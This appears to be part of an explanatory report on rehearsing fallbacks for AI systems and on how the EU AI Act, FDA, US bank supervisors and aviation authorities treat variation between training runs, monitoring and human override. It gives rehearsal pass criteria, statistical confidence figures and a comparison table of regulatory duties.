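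On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were caught in gridlock around the holiday fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cites reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed". Those reports may be incomplete, but only a rehearsal with the people who will use an override can show beforehand that it works.

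### A rehearsal routine

Operators should rehearse every fallback before deployment and on a schedule afterward. The limits below are examples, and each team should set its own based on the harm a delay would cause.

| Rehearsal | When | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Feed dangerous commands into the vehicle's learned controller at random moments, in a simulator and on a test track | After every software change | The backup prevents a collision in all of 299 trials |
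| Shut down the decision module while the vehicle is moving | After every software change | The vehicle brakes by itself every time |
| Run the fixed refund cases on the previous version, then give it all live work for an hour | Monthly | At least 176 of 200 cases are right, and the change takes less than 30 minutes |
| Have doctors judge past patients without the scan ensemble | Every three months | They miss no more than 7% of urgent patients |
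| Simulate calls from all 1,000 vehicles within ten minutes, with half the connections down | Every six months | Every vehicle is out of traffic within five minutes, answered or not |
| Ask the fire service to call the operator without warning | Monthly | Someone with authority to move vehicles answers within two minutes |

Passing all 299 trials supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, provided the trials include wet roads, heavy loads and worn brakes.

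Some rehearsals should take place at night or during holidays, when the most experienced staff are away. The team should time each rehearsal from when the fault begins, not from when someone notices it, because people can be harmed in between. If a fallback fails its rehearsal, the system should run only with someone checking every output until the fallback passes. Where nobody could check in time, as in a moving vehicle, it should not run at all.

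## What regulators and standards require

Regulators ask for consistent performance, testing, monitoring and a way to stop a failing system, but they mostly let the developer decide what is sufficient. Their rules also focus on the one system that people will use, so a developer can usually comply without knowing whether a second training run would have produced a worse system.

### The EU AI Act

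The European Union's AI Act sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit, select job applicants or form part of a medical device. The most relevant requirement here, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that these systems reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

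That wording clearly covers drift. It probably covers execution variation too, because the article also requires resilience against inconsistencies within the system. It covers training variation only indirectly. Each retrained version that a company puts into use has to comply, but a company that trains ten models and sells one does not have to report on the other nine.

The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but Article 15 does not require a margin of error. A provider could declare 95% accuracy after 95 correct answers in 100 cases or after 9,500 in 10,000. The smaller test is compatible with a true accuracy of about 89% to 98%, and the larger with 94.6% to 95.4%.

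Under Article 15, robustness "may" include backup and fail-safe plans, so a provider can choose other means. But developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. A lender's model creates such a loop if it rejects a group of people who would have repaid and is then retrained only on the people it accepted. The new data contain no repayments from the rejected group, so retraining doesn't correct the mistake.

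Three other articles fill in parts of the picture:

- Article 9 requires tests before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. The provider picks the values.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state. It doesn't ask anyone to measure how often those people catch an error, which is a weakness given how mixed the evidence on human checks is.
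- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written monitoring plan. It sets no limit on how long a rise in failures may go unnoticed.

The meaning of "appropriate" is open enough that a legal study, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes its own tests for it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act makes the appropriate level depend on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If retraining with several seeds became normal practice in a field, a regulator could therefore start to expect it without any change in the law.

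The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to start, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses named in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of Annex I products.

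### Medical devices in the United States

A company that retrains a medical model may have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts. For the hospital group's scan ensemble, they might look like this:

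1. A description of the planned modifications. Every three months, the developer will retrain the ensemble on new patients from the same eight hospitals.
2. The method for developing, validating and introducing each modification. The new version must pass a fixed test on patients whose records played no part in training, and otherwise the old version stays.
3. An assessment of the impact. An update might help most patients but miss more bleeds in people who take blood thinners, so the developer will test that group separately.

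The full guidance divides the second part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to the FDA's table of contents. In slides on a related draft for all devices, the FDA calls for acceptance criteria fixed in advance and describes the plan as part of the device's marketing authorisation. The guidance is only a recommendation, but a company can't use an approved plan to justify a change the plan leaves out. The plan for the scan ensemble, for example, wouldn't cover adding a new diagnosis.

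Frequent updates leave fewer new patients for each test, which makes it more likely that a good model will fail. The eight hospitals see about 250 urgent patients in three months. An update could miss at most 10 of them and still show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 7%. An ensemble with a true miss rate of 5% would fail that test about 70% of the time, compared with 17% of the time on 1,000 patients, about a year's worth. The developer could reuse old test patients, but with repeated use the choice of model would gradually be fitted to those patients. Yearly updates would suit this plan better.

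The FDA's broader guidance on the whole life of such devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". MedTech Dive reported that the final version was on the agency's second-tier list for fiscal 2026. It has since moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

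For generative systems, which produce text or other content, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper treats variable outputs to similar inputs as one reason these devices need a different approach. The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first pass benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then show that it works under realistic conditions, for example in a silent trial. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that one possible test would be whether the device performs consistently for the patients expected to use it.

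Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) also says the agency may accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review sampled cases. This makes sense for a device that drafts appointment letters, but not where harm is irreversible, because failures can harm patients before monitoring detects a problem.

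### Banking in the United States

For 15 years, American banks followed SR 11-7, a guidance letter on model risk. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

The new text describes good practice in general terms. A bank tests a model on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, and compares alternative assumptions and methods. Someone independent enough to challenge the work reviews it. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with real outcomes, and if the results cross thresholds it has set, decides whether to adjust or rebuild the model. Validation normally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model early, with limits or closer monitoring.

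The agencies do not mention repeated training in the guidance, but they ask banks to consider risks that several models share, such as common data or methods. This is relevant to the danger of many lenders refusing the same borrower. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives guidance that is not enforceable. It states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. Examiners can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models.

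The guidance covers learned models such as credit scores but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It would therefore not cover a bank's refund agent, although the agencies say the bank's own risk management should still govern such a system. According to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October 2026 (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*), the three agencies were nevertheless questioning banks about limits on their AI agents, monitoring of the agents' actions, and ways to shut them down.

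In November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for what earlier documents called AI, so the term does not indicate how capable a system is. The OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure could have more serious consequences, whatever the technology. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

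National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists procedures for suspending a system or reversing harmful actions, along with records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. But the framework creates no new requirements, and it guides only the OCC's own examiners, not those at the other two federal banking agencies. Researchers have proposed reliability profiles for financial agents that would be more specific, but these are only a draft.

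### Aviation and models that learn in service

Aviation authorities distinguish between models that stay fixed after approval and models that keep learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models frozen at the time of approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance makes the same distinction, calling the two kinds "learned" and "learning" AI. A company can test a learned model before approval much as it tests other software, but evidence about a learning model goes out of date as soon as the model changes, so somebody has to keep checking the model in flight.

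EASA's paper is also unusual because it covers the training method. EASA asks applicants to analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when the training data changes slightly, and lists random starting weights as another possible source of instability. The natural way to do this is to train several times and compare the results. The paper doesn't specify how many runs are needed, and it is guidance rather than law. EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025.

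### Numerical targets

Conventional safety engineering often states how rare a failure has to be. US regulations for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the accompanying guidance defines as about one per billion flight hours. The guidance allows about one per 10 million hours for hazardous failures and one per 100,000 for major ones. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety levels. For functions that work continuously, the lowest level permits one to ten dangerous failures per million hours, and the highest permits one to ten per billion.

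The AI texts set no comparable numerical limit. Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no figure, and the US bank guidance leaves thresholds to each bank. Developers of medical AI propose their own acceptance criteria in a change plan, but the FDA reviews those criteria before approval.

However, the contrast is smaller than it looks, because the aviation and industrial figures apply mainly to random hardware faults, such as a sensor wearing out. For software, engineers have to follow stricter design and verification methods as the danger increases. They do not claim a failure rate for the code because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, testing it against a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take lifetimes. A frozen neural network has the same problem, and it also lacks the readable logic that lets people review ordinary code.

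A single limit for all AI systems would make little sense, because a missed bleed is far more serious than a wrong refund. A more useful rule would require each developer to state its own limit, the number of independent trials, and the confidence those trials support.

### Binding duties and recommendations

The table asks of each text whether the developer needs results from several training runs, or only evidence about the system it releases.

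| Force | Text | Main demand | Several training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14, 15 and 72 | Consistent performance, tests against preset thresholds, human oversight, monitoring | No, the duties concern the system placed on the market or put into use |
| Binding | American rule on aircraft systems | Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable | No, the rule concerns the aircraft's design |
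| Limits the company that holds it | Change plan that the FDA has authorised | Updates must stay within the plan | Only if the plan includes them |
| Recommendation | FDA guidance on change plans | Planned changes, method, impact | The FDA's summary does not mention them |
| Draft | FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | Advice on the content of applications | No duty of any kind while it is a draft |
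| Recommendation | Federal Reserve guidance SR 26-2 | Validation, comparison with outcomes, monitoring | No |
| Advice to examiners | OCC framework for generative AI and agents | Control in proportion to consequences | It creates no new duties |
| Guidance | EASA concept paper | Assurance of frozen models | Comes closest, by asking for an analysis of the algorithm's stability |
| Plan for future work | FAA roadmap | Separate treatment of learned and learning AI | No |

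NIST AI 800-4, the American review of monitoring problems, adds no duties either.

### Whether testing the released system is enough

The case for the regulators' approach is strong. Patients are affected only by the model their hospital installs, so good models from other training runs don't help them if that one is bad. A test that resembles real use and contains enough independent cases puts an upper bound on the installed model's failure rate, even if the training run was lucky. Repeating the training can also cost far more than testing, and a bank that rents a language model can't retrain it.

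The argument weakens when the tests omit conditions the model will meet in use. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models scored similarly on familiar cameras but differently on an unfamiliar one. A regulator who sees only one of those models, with good results on familiar cameras, has no warning of this difference. If a developer trains ten copies of a model and they disagree about photographs from a new clinic, the developer knows which photographs to investigate before the clinic starts using the model.

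The argument weakens further when a regulator approves updates in advance. Each doctor takes a licensing exam, but medical schools also need accreditation. Approving a change plan is like accrediting the school, because the FDA agrees to future models that nobody has trained yet. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain every month for three years, and the outcomes are independent. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 36 updates puts a bad model into use.

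| Share of retrained models that are bad | The test lets through 5% of bad models | The test cannot detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 30% |

A developer can learn which row applies by training the model repeatedly, whereas testing only the first model gives almost no information about this. For example, 29 runs without a bad model would make the 10% row unlikely. The runs help with the right-hand column only if the developer uses harsher tests than the release test, because otherwise the same fault stays hidden in every model.

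Regulators have good reason to ask for several training runs before they approve a plan for future versions of a model, and when the available tests could miss serious harm. For a single frozen model with a thorough test, extra runs would add much less, and the money might be better spent on more test cases.

When retraining is too expensive, a regulator can still ask how many models the developer trained and how it chose the one it submitted. These questions take almost no effort to answer. The answers matter because a developer that tests enough unacceptable models will probably have one that passes by luck.
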